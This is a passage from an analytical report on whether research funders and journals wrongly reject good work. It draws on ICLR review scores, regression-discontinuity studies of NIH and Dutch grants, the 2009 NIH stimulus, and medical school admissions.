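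The rejection of all 14 of the most cited papers is weaker evidence against the editors than it sounds. They accepted only 62 manuscripts, about 8% of those that were eventually published. If acceptance had been unrelated to citations, there would still have been about a one in three chance that the editors would accept none of the top 14. If accepted papers had been three times as likely as the others to reach the top 14, that chance would have been about 5%. The editors therefore probably had little ability to spot the papers that would be cited most, particularly as publication in a famous journal should have brought the papers they accepted more citations. But the result does not show that they did worse than chance. Desk rejections made up 76% of all rejections, so we would expect about 11 of the 14 to be desk rejections even if editors had no special dislike of exceptional work.

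These papers may not have suited the journals that rejected them. Bloom (2014) replied in *Peer review and gatekeeping* that editors at the *British Medical Journal* look for work that could affect clinical practice and interest a broad readership, and don't try to predict citations. Bloom was the journal's executive editor and had a reason to defend it, but a desk rejection can mean that a good paper is a poor fit.

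One way to account for a journal's effect on citations is to compare a rejected manuscript with other papers in the journal that later published it. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* does this for ecology. On average, previously rejected manuscripts received only about 40% as many citations as the median paper in their new journal. The earlier rejection evidently gave some indication of how much attention the work would receive, even though a second set of editors had accepted it.

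### Golden tickets

If rejected work includes some missed successes, a funder with a little more money needs a way to find them. One idea is a golden ticket, which lets a single reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given reviewers such a vote in one of its programs since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. The argument for golden tickets is that averaging scores favors proposals nobody objects to over those that one well-informed person sees as exceptional. However, one unusually high score may be mostly noise, which averaging is meant to remove.

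Wang tested the idea on 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020, when the conference used a different scoring scale. Three to five reviewers usually scored each paper. The outcome was each paper's citation percentile after two years, relative to other submissions from the same year.

Wang tested various rules for choosing which rejected papers would have filled a few extra places at the conference each year. He compared each rule with a lottery among all the rejected papers. Some funders already hold lotteries among proposals that pass an initial review. The table shows the results when the extra places equaled 10% of the number of accepted papers.

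| Rule | Rejected papers chosen first | Citation percentile relative to lottery (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | Highest average score | +6.63 (4.11 to 8.66) |
| Highest score | Highest single score | +5.61 (3.59 to 8.47) |
| Score variance | Most disagreement, in either direction | +1.91 (−0.26 to 4.29) |
| Lone supporter | Largest gap between the top two scores, adjusted for the average and the number of reviewers | −1.12 (−3.58 to 1.02) |

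The panel mean beat the lone-supporter rule by 7.75 points, with an interval from 4.35 to 11.09. Its advantage over the lottery was 10.69 points when the number of places was only 1% of the number of papers the conference had accepted. That advantage shrank as the number of places grew, as expected if the best rejected papers were concentrated near the acceptance line. The differences are modest, since 6.63 points is only about a quarter of a standard deviation among rejected papers.

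The lone-supporter rule did about as well as the lottery. Wang treated two rules as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference stayed within five percentile points of zero. The lone-supporter rule met this test at the 10% budget but not at 5%, where the estimate was less precise. Wang chose the five-point margin after seeing preliminary results, which is a reason to give the intervals more weight than the word "equivalent".

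Ranking by the highest score worked well, but this doesn't by itself support golden tickets, because a paper with one very high score usually has a high average too, and the advantage disappeared once Wang adjusted for the average. Wang also matched papers that had the same average score, year and number of reviewers, where only one paper in each pair had any score good enough for acceptance. In the 698 pairs with known outcomes, having a reviewer who gave such a score made a difference of 0.17 percentile points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76.

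Missing data are a serious weakness. Wang could not establish citation outcomes for 30% of the rejected papers. Coverage was at least 96% for each year from 2017 to 2021 but only 55 to 61% from 2022 to 2024. Under three assumptions about the missing papers, the panel mean still beat the lottery by 5 to 10 points, while the lone-supporter rule stayed slightly below it. Without any assumptions, the lone-supporter rule could be about 30 points better or worse than the lottery. For it to beat the lottery by five points, the papers it chose whose outcomes are missing would have to average about 18 points above other rejected papers from their year, which seems unlikely but possible.

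The study also simulates golden tickets from scores, and no ICLR reviewer actually had one. About 62% of the rejected papers had at least one reviewer whose score was good enough for acceptance. Reviewers who could rescue only one paper would have to choose among their favorites, and might use knowledge that their scores did not record. Wang suggests that Villum Fonden's records could show whether they do. So far, published research on its program has covered how grantees perceive risk but has not compared their results with those of another selection rule.

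### Rare successes

Supporters of golden tickets mostly hope for a few extraordinary projects, and Wang's outcome measure is poorly suited to finding them. A paper cited 10,000 times can rank only slightly above one cited 500 times if both are near the top of their year. A rule could therefore find more breakthroughs and still score no better than a lottery on average percentile.

Some rejected papers are later heavily cited. *ReviewGuard* (2026) lists MMBench, a test for AI models that process images and text, which was rejected with an average review score of 5.25 and later drew 1,618 citations. One paper rejected from NeurIPS 2014 had more citations by 2021 than all but two of the accepted papers. Like famous rejected grants, these examples don't show how often this happens, and a heavily cited paper may have had real faults when reviewers saw it.

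Fan Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used citations between ICLR papers to estimate how far papers redirected later work. Review scores had almost no correlation with this measure, and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average. This could mean that reviewers cannot recognize work that will change a field, but the measure may also be flawed. It was available for only 62% of papers, and it placed Score-Based SDE, an influential paper on image generation that won an ICLR award, at the 26th percentile.

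Authors may know something about their papers that reviewers miss. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (Su, Collina and colleagues, 2025) compared authors' rankings of their own 2023 submissions to ICML, another large machine-learning conference, with the review scores. Among papers with similar scores, those that authors had ranked higher drew more citations. The rankings were also better than the scores at identifying papers with more than 150 citations, though there were only 22 of these. A funder could ask applicants who submit several proposals to rank them, but applicants might rank less honestly if they knew that money depended on the rankings.

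### From papers to grants

The finding most likely to carry over to grants is that review scores are still informative for rejected papers. It appears in machine learning, medicine and economics, and in comparisons among rejected papers, where the boost from acceptance cannot explain it. A funder with money for a few more grants therefore has some reason to start with the highest-scored proposals it rejected, and less reason to assume that proposals that divided the panel have hidden promise.

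The size of the effect may be quite different for grants. Paper reviewers can see the results, while grant reviewers have to guess whether the experiments will work and whether the applicant will carry them out, which should make proposals harder to rank. On the other hand, NeurIPS hides authors' names from reviewers, while grant reviewers usually know who will do the work. Card and DellaVigna's data suggest that considering an author's record along with referees' opinions can improve predictions a good deal, at least when the outcome is citations.

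Rejected papers are a poor guide to how much research is lost when a funder wrongly rejects a proposal. Researchers whose paper is rejected have already done the work and can submit it to another conference within weeks, as many did after NeurIPS 2014. Rejected grant applicants may never start their project, as most of the unsuccessful firms in the Advanced Technology Program's survey had not.

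## Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff

Some applicants win a grant by a point or two, and others miss one by as little. If different reviewers could easily have reversed those decisions, as the NeurIPS experiments suggest, the two groups should be much alike apart from the money. Differences in what they do next should then show what the grant added. This comparison avoids the main difficulty in following up all rejected applicants, whose records are usually weaker from the start.

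Comparing applicants just above and just below a cutoff is the idea behind regression discontinuity. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) traces the design to a 1960 paper by Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell, who wanted to test cause and effect where nobody could assign a treatment at random.

### The jump at the cutoff

The design needs a score for every applicant, a cutoff, and a rule that everyone at or above the cutoff gets a grant. Suppose that higher scores are better. The auditor plots applicants' later results against their scores, then draws one line through the rejected applicants and another through the funded ones. If the scores predict results, both lines slope upward. If the grant made a difference, the lines also fail to meet at the cutoff, and the gap between them is the estimate of that difference:

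τ = lim(x↓c) E[Y | X = x] − lim(x↑c) E[Y | X = x]

Here X is the score, c is the cutoff, Y is the result, and E[Y | X = x] is the average result among applicants with score x. The first limit is the value that the average result for funded applicants approaches as the score falls toward the cutoff. The second is the value that the average result for rejected applicants approaches as the score rises toward it.

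We observe Y(1), the result with this funder's money, for funded applicants and Y(0), the result without it, for rejected applicants. The design assumes that the averages of Y(1) and Y(0) both change smoothly with the score through the cutoff. The gap τ is then the average of Y(1) − Y(0) for applicants right at the cutoff. Under the same assumption, just-rejected applicants would have done about as well with the grant as just-funded applicants did, which gives an estimate of the project counterfactual for them but not for applicants further down the ranking.

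Few funders follow their scores strictly, and the economists Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness have warned that funding applicants out of rank order is common. When scoring above the cutoff raises the chance of a grant but doesn't guarantee one, researchers use a "fuzzy" version of the design, which divides the jump in results at the cutoff by the jump in the share of applicants funded. Suppose that applicants just above the cutoff average 12.6 papers and 90% of them get a grant, while those just below average 12 papers and 30% of them get one. Dividing the jump of 0.6 papers by the jump of 0.6 in the chance of funding gives an effect of one paper per grant.

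That effect applies to applicants whose funding depends on which side of the cutoff they fall, so it leaves out proposals that staff would have funded even below the cutoff. Cattaneo and Titiunik add two conditions. Scoring above the cutoff must not make anyone less likely to get the grant, and it must affect results only through the grant.

### Checking that the two groups are alike

Nobody can test the smoothness assumption directly, but an auditor can look for signs that it fails. One sign is bunching, where there are too many scores just above the cutoff and too few just below. Panel members may cause this by nudging their favorites over the cutoff if they know where it will fall. This is unlikely at NIH, where the cutoff depends on the budget and on all the other applications. It is a bigger risk at a small funder whose staff score proposals and make decisions at the same meeting, since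 they may pick scores to match decisions they have already made.

Another check is to run the same calculation on something the grant could not have changed, such as papers that applicants published before they applied. A jump there means the two groups already differed. An auditor can also test artificial cutoffs, at scores where funding did not change, and should find no jump.

The auditor must then decide how far from the cutoff to look. A narrow band contains few applicants, so chance strongly affects the result, while a wide band includes applicants who are less alike. Researchers usually use a formula to choose the width that minimizes the expected squared error. *Covariate Adjustment in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) notes that such a rule also guards against specification searching, which means trying different choices until one gives the desired answer.

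Coarse scores are also a problem. If a panel gives only whole grades from 1 to 5, the nearest rejected applicants may be a full grade below the nearest funded ones, and the comparison is then valid only if a full grade makes little difference.

### One more paper from a $1.7 million grant

In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) applied the fuzzy version to 54,742 applications for NIH's R01 grants between 1980 and 2000. They needed it mainly because rejected applicants can revise and resubmit their proposals. Among applicants who scored better than the cutoff, 96% eventually got funding for the project, but so did 24% of those who scored worse.

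The average grant was $1.7 million. Jacob and Lefgren estimated that winning one added 0.85 publications over the next five years. Unsuccessful applicants published about 14 over a five-year period. The 95% interval runs from −1.07 to 2.77, so the grants may have added no publications and probably added no more than about three. The estimated 8% gain in citations was also too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

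A check on past records suggests that the estimate of 0.85 papers is too low, because winners at the cutoff had published 5.5 fewer papers than comparable losers in the ten years before they applied. A simpler comparison, which adjusted for scores and earlier publications, gave 1.18 papers, and Jacob and Lefgren consider that figure more likely to be too high. By either estimate, the effect is small compared with what these researchers published without the grant.

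NIH's postdoctoral fellowships added almost the same number of papers, 0.86, but this was an increase of about 20% because young scientists publish less. The fellowship is often their main or only source of funding, whereas an established scientist who doesn't get an R01 may have other ways to continue.

To see whether rejected R01 applicants had found other support, Jacob and Lefgren read the acknowledgments in papers that a sample of about 500 researchers had published three to five years after applying. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding. Papers by rejected applicants were less likely to list NIH, but just as likely to list at least one source. Many of these researchers apparently relied on coauthors' grants, smaller funders or their own institutions. There was less evidence that other large agencies replaced the lost money, since winning an R01 reduced a researcher's funding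 from the National Science Foundation by only about $22,000. Because the acknowledgments cover only published work, they can't be used to count the rejected projects that were abandoned.

Grants seem to matter more where other funding is scarce. *The Impact of Research Grants on Publications and Patents Across Disciplines* (Adda, Oliboni and Ottaviani, 2023) examines 13,474 applications to the Research Council of Norway, the country's main funder in every field. It estimates that a grant added 5.14 articles in the second to fourth years after the application, compared with an average of 9.07 for unfunded applicants. It also cites a study which found that emergency grants to Soviet scientists after the end of the USSR more than doubled publications and helped keep people in science.

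The Norwegian estimate could be too high. Overall, funded applicants published only about three more articles than unfunded ones, so an effect of five would mean that borderline applicants benefited unusually strongly. Adda and colleagues also lacked full panel records and had to infer each cutoff. Still, the contrast with NIH fits Jacob and Lefgren's explanation that much of a grant's effect depends on what the applicant would have had without it.

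### Early grants lead to later grants

A grant can also affect a career by making the next grant easier to win. Sociologists call this kind of self-reinforcing success the Matthew effect. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) tested for it among applicants for the Dutch Veni grant, which gives recent PhDs €250,000. The Dutch research council awarded these grants strictly by evaluation score, so the study didn't need the fuzzy version. The table compares the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

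| | Just-funded | Just-rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 28% | 19% |

Over eight years, applicants just above the cutoff also received about €180,000 more from the main Dutch and European grant programs, excluding the Veni itself, than those just below it. Applicants with neighboring ranks elsewhere in the competition showed no such differences. The winners did not outperform the others in publications, citations or h-index, so better work does not explain their later success.

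Part of the gap arose because losers applied less often. If 59% of them had applied and they had kept their success rate of one in four, about 15% would have won a mid-career grant. By this rough calculation, application rates account for about five of the 16 percentage points. An article in ESB, a Dutch economics magazine, argues that the problem would remain even if losers applied more. It recommends that the council stop treating earlier grants as a sign of an applicant's quality and pay more attention to the research idea.

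*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication published in eLife, looked for the same effect in 109,624 applications pooled by the Austrian Science Fund and five other funders. Among early-career applicants, 26% of those funded won a later grant from the same funder, compared with 15% of those rejected. Most of the funders' programs had no strict cutoff, so the researchers estimated the cutoffs and compared the five funded and five rejected applications closest to each one. In this group, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference of about 3 percentage points before rounding. Most of the 11-point gap among all early-career applicants therefore reflects differences between the applicants.

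Even with 1,699 applicants in the borderline group, the estimate leaves roughly a 9% chance that the grant had no positive effect. One of eLife's reviewers nevertheless called the evidence for the Matthew effect very strong. The replication also used a statistical model of all the applicants to infer their unobserved quality from review scores and citations. According to the model, an average applicant had a 36% chance of applying again within five years after winning and a 29% chance after losing, while winning did not improve later review scores. This is consistent with Bol and colleagues' conclusion that rejection discourages people from competing. But the effect near the cutoff is much smaller than in the Dutch data and varies between funders. At the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, borderline applicants who lost were more likely to win later, perhaps because the agency offers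 bridge grants to highly ranked applicants it rejects.

A British study of early-career medical grants, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, also found that winners later brought in more research income but otherwise showed no overall difference in academic output. However, women who won gained more citations than women who did not win.

An audit that treats later grants as proof that a funder chose well would credit the funder for its own influence on other committees and on who keeps applying.

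### Do just-rejected applicants become better scientists?

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) seems to show the opposite. It compared junior scientists who applied for NIH R01 grants between 1990 and 2005, 561 of them just above the funding cutoff and 623 just below it. The two groups looked alike on 11 characteristics, including earlier publications and citations, and a test found no clear sign of bunching at the cutoff.

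Over the next five years, 16.1% of the papers by narrowly rejected applicants were among the 5% most cited for their field and year, compared with 13.3% of those by narrowly funded applicants. The rejected group published about as many papers per person, despite receiving $290,000 less from NIH on average. But these figures cover only people who remained active in the NIH system, and rejection raised the chance of disappearing from that system permanently by about 12.6 percentage points.

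If the weaker scientists in the rejected group were more likely to leave, those who stayed would look better even if rejection had taught them nothing. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by removing people from the funded group until the same share remained in both groups. They removed those with the fewest highly cited papers and the most papers overall, which raised the funded group's success rate as much as possible. The rejected group still did better, and Wang and colleagues concluded that failure had probably improved the scientists who persisted.

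The eLife replication found a similar advantage for rejected applicants among borderline applicants who applied again five years later. Between the two applications, the rejected applicants' papers drew 6.35 times the average citations for their field and year, compared with 3.90 times for the funded applicants' papers. But later citations showed no clear difference when the comparison included borderline applicants who never applied again. No funder showed the effect when the researchers used a ten-year gap, and one of eLife's reviewers noted that the five-year result seemed to come from a single funder, the Austrian Science Fund.

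The likely explanation is collider bias. Whether someone applies again depends on both the earlier funding decision and how well their research is going, so looking only at people who reapply can make rejection and success appear linked when they aren't.

Suppose ten applicants are narrowly funded and ten are narrowly rejected. In each group, four people average 10 citations per paper and six average 5, and the grant doesn't change these averages. Five of the funded applicants apply again, two from the stronger set and three from the weaker. Among the rejected applicants, only the four stronger ones are confident enough to apply again.

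| Average citations per paper | Just-funded | Just-rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All ten applicants | 7 | 7 |
| Those who apply again | 7 | 10 |
| After removing one weaker funded reapplicant | 7.5 | 10 |

The rejected reapplicants average three more citations per paper than the funded ones, even though rejection improved nobody. The last row removes the weakest funded person to equalize the number of reapplicants, similar to Wang and colleagues' test. Most of the lead remains because the rejected reapplicants are the best four in their group, while the funded reapplicants are a cross-section of theirs.

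This does not prove Wang and colleagues wrong about NIH, which was not one of the six funders. They found no difference in past records between the just-funded and just-rejected applicants who stayed, which is some evidence against selective dropout. But people may also stay or leave because of how their work goes after the decision, which past records would not show. Regression discontinuity cannot remove this bias either, because it makes the groups alike when they apply, and the sorting happens afterwards. An auditor should therefore start with results for everyone near the cutoff, including people who left research.

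### The same jump from a good ranking and a bad one

Even a perfect comparison at the cutoff would not show whether a funder ranks proposals well. Suppose there are three funders, and every grant they make adds exactly two papers to what the applicant would have published anyway. One funder ranks applicants well, one ranks them at random, and one ranks them backwards. The comparison would find the same two-paper effect for all three.

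| Average papers | Far below the line | Just below | Just above | Far above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking | 4 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Random ranking | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Backward ranking | 12 | 8 | 10 | 6 |

The jump at the cutoff is two papers in every row. It measures the effect of funding on borderline applicants, which was the same in all three cases. Judging how well the funder ranked applicants requires looking at how results change further from the cutoff, which a comparison of only borderline applicants leaves out.

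The design assumes that funded and rejected applicants are nearly interchangeable at the cutoff. Arnout van de Rijt, one of the researchers behind the Veni study, told Physics World (*Early-career failure can lead to future success, according to US study*, 2019) that comparing people around a threshold is an excellent way to study "the consequences of getting a lucky break". The more the funding decision depends on luck, the better the comparison measures the grant's effect and the less it measures the funder's judgment.

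The Veni data show that a ranking can be informative even when outcomes don't jump at the funding cutoff. Higher-ranked applicants had more publications and citations after the competition, but crossing the cutoff made no visible difference to either. They also had more before the competition, and rank was about as strongly related to publications and citations then as it was afterward. The committees evidently recognized people with good records, but there is no sign in these measures that they saw promise beyond those records.

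An auditor could test the funder's ranking by checking whether higher-ranked applicants had better outcomes on each side of the cutoff. Among funded applicants, this test suffers from range restriction: they all ranked highly, which can weaken the observed relationship between rank and outcome. Among rejected applicants, the auditor can see only what they did without the grant.

### Is the line in the right place?

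The jump in outcomes at the cutoff is much more useful for deciding how many grants to make. A funder that lowers its cutoff slightly will fund the best proposals it now rejects, and one that raises it slightly will drop its weakest grants. In both cases, the funder needs to compare what a grant near the cutoff adds with the best other use of the money. Relying on the average over all grants can lead it to the wrong decision.

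Suppose two funders each make 20 equal-sized grants, and the money for one grant would produce three units of value if spent elsewhere. The figures show the value each grant adds, or would add, beyond what the applicant would have done anyway.

| Value added per grant | Funder A | Funder B |
|---|---|---|
| First ten grants | 10 | 4 |
| Last ten grants | 1 | 4 |
| Average over all 20 grants | 5.5 | 4 |
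| First rejected proposals, if funded | 1 | 4 |

Funder A has the better average, but it should raise its cutoff. Its last ten grants produce ten units in total, and the same money would produce 30 elsewhere. Funder B has a lower average but should make more grants, since the first proposals it rejects would each add four units. A comparison at the cutoff would give the right answer in both cases, because it would show a jump of one unit at Funder A and four at Funder B.

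In the NIH data, the average cost per paper can be far lower than the cost of each paper a grant adds. An R01 winner near the cutoff published about 15 papers in five years, so a $1.7 million grant works out to about $110,000 per paper. If the grant added only 0.85 papers, each additional paper cost about $2 million, or roughly $600,000 at the most favorable end of Jacob and Lefgren's interval. The true cost to science is probably lower, because an R01 can free other funders' money for other researchers. Jacob and Lefgren stress that total funding could still be very valuable even if losing one grant makes little difference to the person who loses it.

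Funders may have little incentive to compare applicants near the cutoff. Jacob and Lefgren mention that an agency that wants credit for as much research as possible would choose the projects with the highest output per dollar, whether or not they needed its money. The projects such an agency funded could have excellent average output, with almost no jump in output at the cutoff.

Comparing applicants at the cutoff cannot show whether a funder with a fixed budget should swap its last grants for its first rejections, because the comparison relies on the assumption that just-rejected applicants would have done as well with a grant as the people just above them. To find out whether it put some outstanding proposals just below the line, the funder would have to fund a few of them or follow those that went ahead with similar funding from elsewhere.

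### When there is no jump

A near-zero jump in outcomes at the cutoff doesn't show that a funder's choices are no better than chance, because the jump doesn't measure how well the funder ranked the proposals. It could mean that the funder is wasting its money, but the auditor can conclude this only after considering several other explanations.

| Why results may not differ at the line | What an auditor could look for | What it would mean for the funder |
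|---|---|---|
| Other funders paid for the rejected projects | The projects went ahead on similar budgets | Its choice of projects may be good, but they did not depend on its money |
| Extra money was of little use | Rejected applicants had less money and did as well | Smaller or fewer grants might lose little |
| Funded applicants helped rejected ones | Joint papers, shared data or equipment | The grants were worth more than the jump suggests |
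| The grant changed something else | Different topics, risks or careers, with similar numbers of papers | The audit needs a measure closer to the funder's aims |
| The groups already differed | A jump in past records | The estimate could be too low or too high |
| There were too few applicants | An interval that includes valuable effects | The result settles very little |

A comparison can have several of these problems at once. Jacob and Lefgren found signs that rejected R01 applicants drew on other funding, and that applicants on either side of the cutoff may have had different past records. Their confidence interval for the effect of funding included zero even with more than 54,000 applications. A small AI safety funder might have only a few hundred applicants, and could easily miss an effect large enough to justify its whole budget.

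A competition can also change what people do whether or not they win. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, reanalyzed an experiment in Malawi that offered students a cash award for scoring in the top 15% on an exam. Receiving the award appeared to raise students' later test scores. But the competition itself lowered scores by more than twice as much, possibly because the target discouraged students who thought they could not reach it. A comparison at the cutoff could not detect this effect, because students on both sides had faced the same competition. Imai and colleagues could estimate it because the experiment also randomly assigned some students to a group with no award. Their estimate required further assumptions about how students would have ranked under each system.

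A grant program may have similar effects, good or bad. Its call for proposals might lead many researchers, including some who never receive a grant, to start thinking about a neglected problem. Or hundreds of applicants might spend weeks on proposals that are rejected. Neither effect would appear as a jump in outcomes at the funding cutoff.

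## Rejected proposals that were funded after all

A rejected proposal sometimes gets the funder's money after all. This can happen when a legislature enlarges the budget after the decisions, staff overrule the reviewers' scores, or a lottery decides who gets a grant. An auditor can then observe what the project achieves with a grant instead of inferring it from what the applicant did without one. How well these projects represent the other rejected proposals depends on who chose them and how far down the ranking they were.

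### The 2009 stimulus at NIH

In February 2009 a US economic stimulus law gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years, on top of an annual budget of $25 to 30 billion. NIH used about $1.7 billion of it for applications that reviewers had rated well but that missed the payline. The applicants had written their proposals before they knew about the extra money, so it had not attracted a different kind of project.

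*Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) studied grants from NIH's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), where most of the researchers worked. It compared 165 R01 grants that the institute could make only because of the stimulus with 458 that met its payline in the same year.

| | Stimulus grants | Regular grants |
|---|---|---|
| Median funding | $1.03 million | $1.87 million |
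| Median duration | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| Publications per grant by May 2014 | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.15 | 2.03 |

Citation impact here is a count of articles, each weighted by how often others cited it relative to similar articles of the same age. The small difference in the last row could easily be due to chance.

Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, studied the whole agency and reached a less favorable conclusion about the stimulus projects. They compared 2,790 stimulus projects with 9,866 regular projects from the same calls for proposals, judging each project by its most-cited paper. The stimulus projects' papers had 9.9% fewer citations, and 13.8% fewer per dollar. Stimulus projects were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper among the top 5% in the sample, but no more likely to produce nothing. Most of the gap in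 citations came from R01 grants, which Danthi and colleagues had also studied, so the mix of grant types does not explain the difference between the two studies' results.

Chance might explain it. Citation impact varied widely among the heart and lung grants, and the middle half of the stimulus grants ranged from 0.73 to 4.68 per $1 million. A rough calculation from that spread suggests that the typical stimulus grant could have had between about 20% less and about 40% more impact per dollar than the typical regular grant. That range includes a true shortfall of 14%.

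The two studies also seem to count dollars differently. Park and colleagues left out records of continuation funding, and their average regular project cost only $364,000, which looks like the first year of a grant. If so, their comparison per dollar favors the regular projects, which usually received money for more years. Danthi and colleagues counted all the money, but their comparison may favor the stimulus grants. If the first million dollars of a project buys more than the second, a small grant will look efficient whatever the quality of the proposal. Many of the regular grants had also barely finished by May 2014, so their last papers would be missing.

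Another difference is that Danthi and colleagues compared medians, which hardly change if a few regular grants produce extraordinary papers. Park and colleagues found that regular projects produced such papers more often.

Even without these differences in method, both findings could be true of a funder that ranks proposals sensibly. The regular grants include the proposals that reviewers liked best, which raise the average. Proposals just below the funding line could therefore do worse than the average regular grant and still do as well as the weakest ones. An auditor needs the comparison with the weakest grants to find wrongly rejected proposals. Park and colleagues wanted to make it, but they had no review scores.

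Neither study tested clear rejections. According to NHLBI's *About the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009*, most applications had to rank between the 15.1 and 25.0 percentiles to receive stimulus money, with limits of 30 for new investigators and 35 for early-stage investigators. The institute also generally wanted projects that could make significant advances in two years. The stimulus grants therefore went to near misses that staff had picked partly for speed. The results suggest that the institute could have extended its funding cutoff by about ten percentiles without losing many citations per dollar, but they don't show how an application at the 60th percentile would have performed.

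Park and colleagues' data support less well their further suggestion that NIH may have little insight beyond what team size, past funding, the applicant's institution and other recorded facts reveal. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared when they adjusted for these facts. But the strongest predictor was team size, which they measured by counting the authors listed on the project's papers. A project that produces more papers will tend to have more authors, so the adjustment probably removed part of the difference they were trying to explain.

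The stimulus also paid for some of NIH's small-business awards. Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI, summarizes a study that compared 19 of these awards with 479 regular ones and found similar or only slightly better results for the regular awards. Gowder suggests this might justify nearly doubling the program, but 19 companies are weak evidence for such a large expansion because a few of them could change the result.

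### Students that medical schools had turned down

In admissions, extra places have sometimes gone to applicants the selectors had rejected. In 1979 the Texas legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the season. The school had already rejected them, largely because of impressions from interviews in which each interviewer asked whatever they liked. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) reports that DeVaul and colleagues followed these students through medical school and one further year of training, and found no meaningful differences between them and the students first accepted in dropout, academic results, clinical performance or honors.

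The late date makes this result more striking, because the strongest rejected applicants had probably found places elsewhere by then. But 50 students are too few to rule out moderate differences. If 10% of them dropped out, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. Medical schools also try to bring every student to a required standard, which may hide differences that would matter to a funder hoping for exceptional work. The result is strongest as evidence against the interviews, which had done the most to separate the two groups.

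A Dutch medical school later provided a larger test. Applicants to the VUmc School of Medical Sciences in Amsterdam could enter a selection procedure that began with a portfolio of activities outside school and ended with academic tests. Rejected applicants automatically entered a lottery for other places, in which better school grades raised the chance of winning. *Bachelor completion and dropout rates of selected, rejected and lottery-admitted medical students* (Vos, Wouters and colleagues, 2019) followed students who started between 2006 and 2009.

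| | Finished in three years | Finished in four years | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected (416) | 64% | 81% | 7% |
| Rejected after the portfolio (169) | 57% | 80% | 8% |
| Rejected after the tests (57) | 51% | 79% | 4% |
| Entered only the lottery (366) | 52% | 74% | 9% |

Vos and colleagues report no significant differences between the selected students and either group of rejected ones, but the gap for those who had failed the tests was significant before correcting for multiple comparisons. In the two rejected groups combined, 56% finished in three years, which is eight percentage points below the selected students, with a margin of error of about eight points on that difference. The selection procedure may therefore have predicted to some extent who would finish on time. It appears to have predicted little about who would finish at all, since the selected and rejected students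 were only about one point apart by the fourth year.

Students who had entered only the lottery did worse than the selected students at both dates. Vos and colleagues think a demanding procedure may discourage applicants who would later struggle, even if the school learns little from the portfolio and tests. Similarly, a funder's long application form might improve its pool of applicants while the reviewers who read the forms add almost nothing. A study of the reviewers alone would not detect this effect.

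### When staff overrule the scores

NIH staff can also pass over an application and fund one with a worse score, which lets researchers compare the staff's judgment with the reviewers'. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, examined 14,276 people who applied for NIH's F32 postdoctoral fellowships between 1996 and 2008. For each institute and funding round, they counted the fellowships and worked out who would have received them if the institute had followed the scores. They called applicants "skipped" if they scored well enough but were not funded, and "reached" if staff funded them despite a worse score.

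Ginther and Heggeness then matched applicants on recorded characteristics such as age, degree and field, and looked at who won NIH research grants four or more years later. Reached applicants were 5.1 percentage points less likely to win one than skipped applicants, and 5.0 points less likely than applicants NIH had funded in order of score.

The comparison with skipped applicants is especially useful because only the reached applicants had the fellowship money, which should have helped them. The skipped applicants still did better than the people who took their places, and unless a fellowship harms a career, they would have done at least as well with one. By this measure they were wrongly rejected, and an auditor can say so without estimating how much a fellowship helps.

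The size of the gap is less certain. Ginther and Heggeness also compared each group with applicants whose low scores had left them unfunded. Reached applicants were 7.8 percentage points more likely than those unfunded applicants to win an R01 grant, and skipped applicants were 8.3 points more likely. The two groups are therefore half a point apart by this measure, compared with almost five points when matched directly with each other. The estimates need not agree exactly, because each averages over a different set of matched people, but a difference this large is a reason for some caution.

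Staff may also have had good reasons that the data do not record. One NIH institute says it considers an applicant's other research support. If staff skipped strong applicants who already had funding, we would expect those applicants to do well later, and skipping them could have been sensible. Ginther and Heggeness argue that the institutes could not see any differences that are missing from the data. But staff read the full application and the reviewers' comments, which the matching did not use.

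The measure of success also favors the reviewers. Later NIH grants depend heavily on peer review, so the study partly tests whether one group of reviewers can predict what another will like. Staff who tried to support a neglected subject would look like poor judges even if they had succeeded. The finding is a reason for a funder to record why its staff depart from the scores, so that someone can later check whether those reasons were right, but it is weaker evidence that staff should never depart from them.

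The same exceptions make comparisons at the cutoff less reliable. Only 37.5% of the 701 institute rounds followed the scores exactly, and because these were mostly small, they included just 10.7% of applicants. Including rounds in which fewer than 10% of decisions departed from the scores raises the share to only 47.9% of applicants. NIH institutes can also move money between rounds and programs after seeing how good the applications are, so the cutoff depends partly on who applied. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that regression discontinuity, even in its fuzzy version, is unsuitable for these fellowships. Their warning applies to Jacob and Lefgren's estimate that a fellowship added 0.86 papers. They object less to using the design for R01 grants, where staff have less discretion.

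### Generous and strict deciders

Contraction, Lakkaraju and colleagues' proposed method for testing algorithms, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. If cases are assigned to decision-makers at random, researchers can also use these differences to see directly how the cases that only the lenient ones approve turn out. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in a 2018 study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. Ginther and Heggeness cite the study as evidence that judges' discretion may lead to more crime or more jailing.

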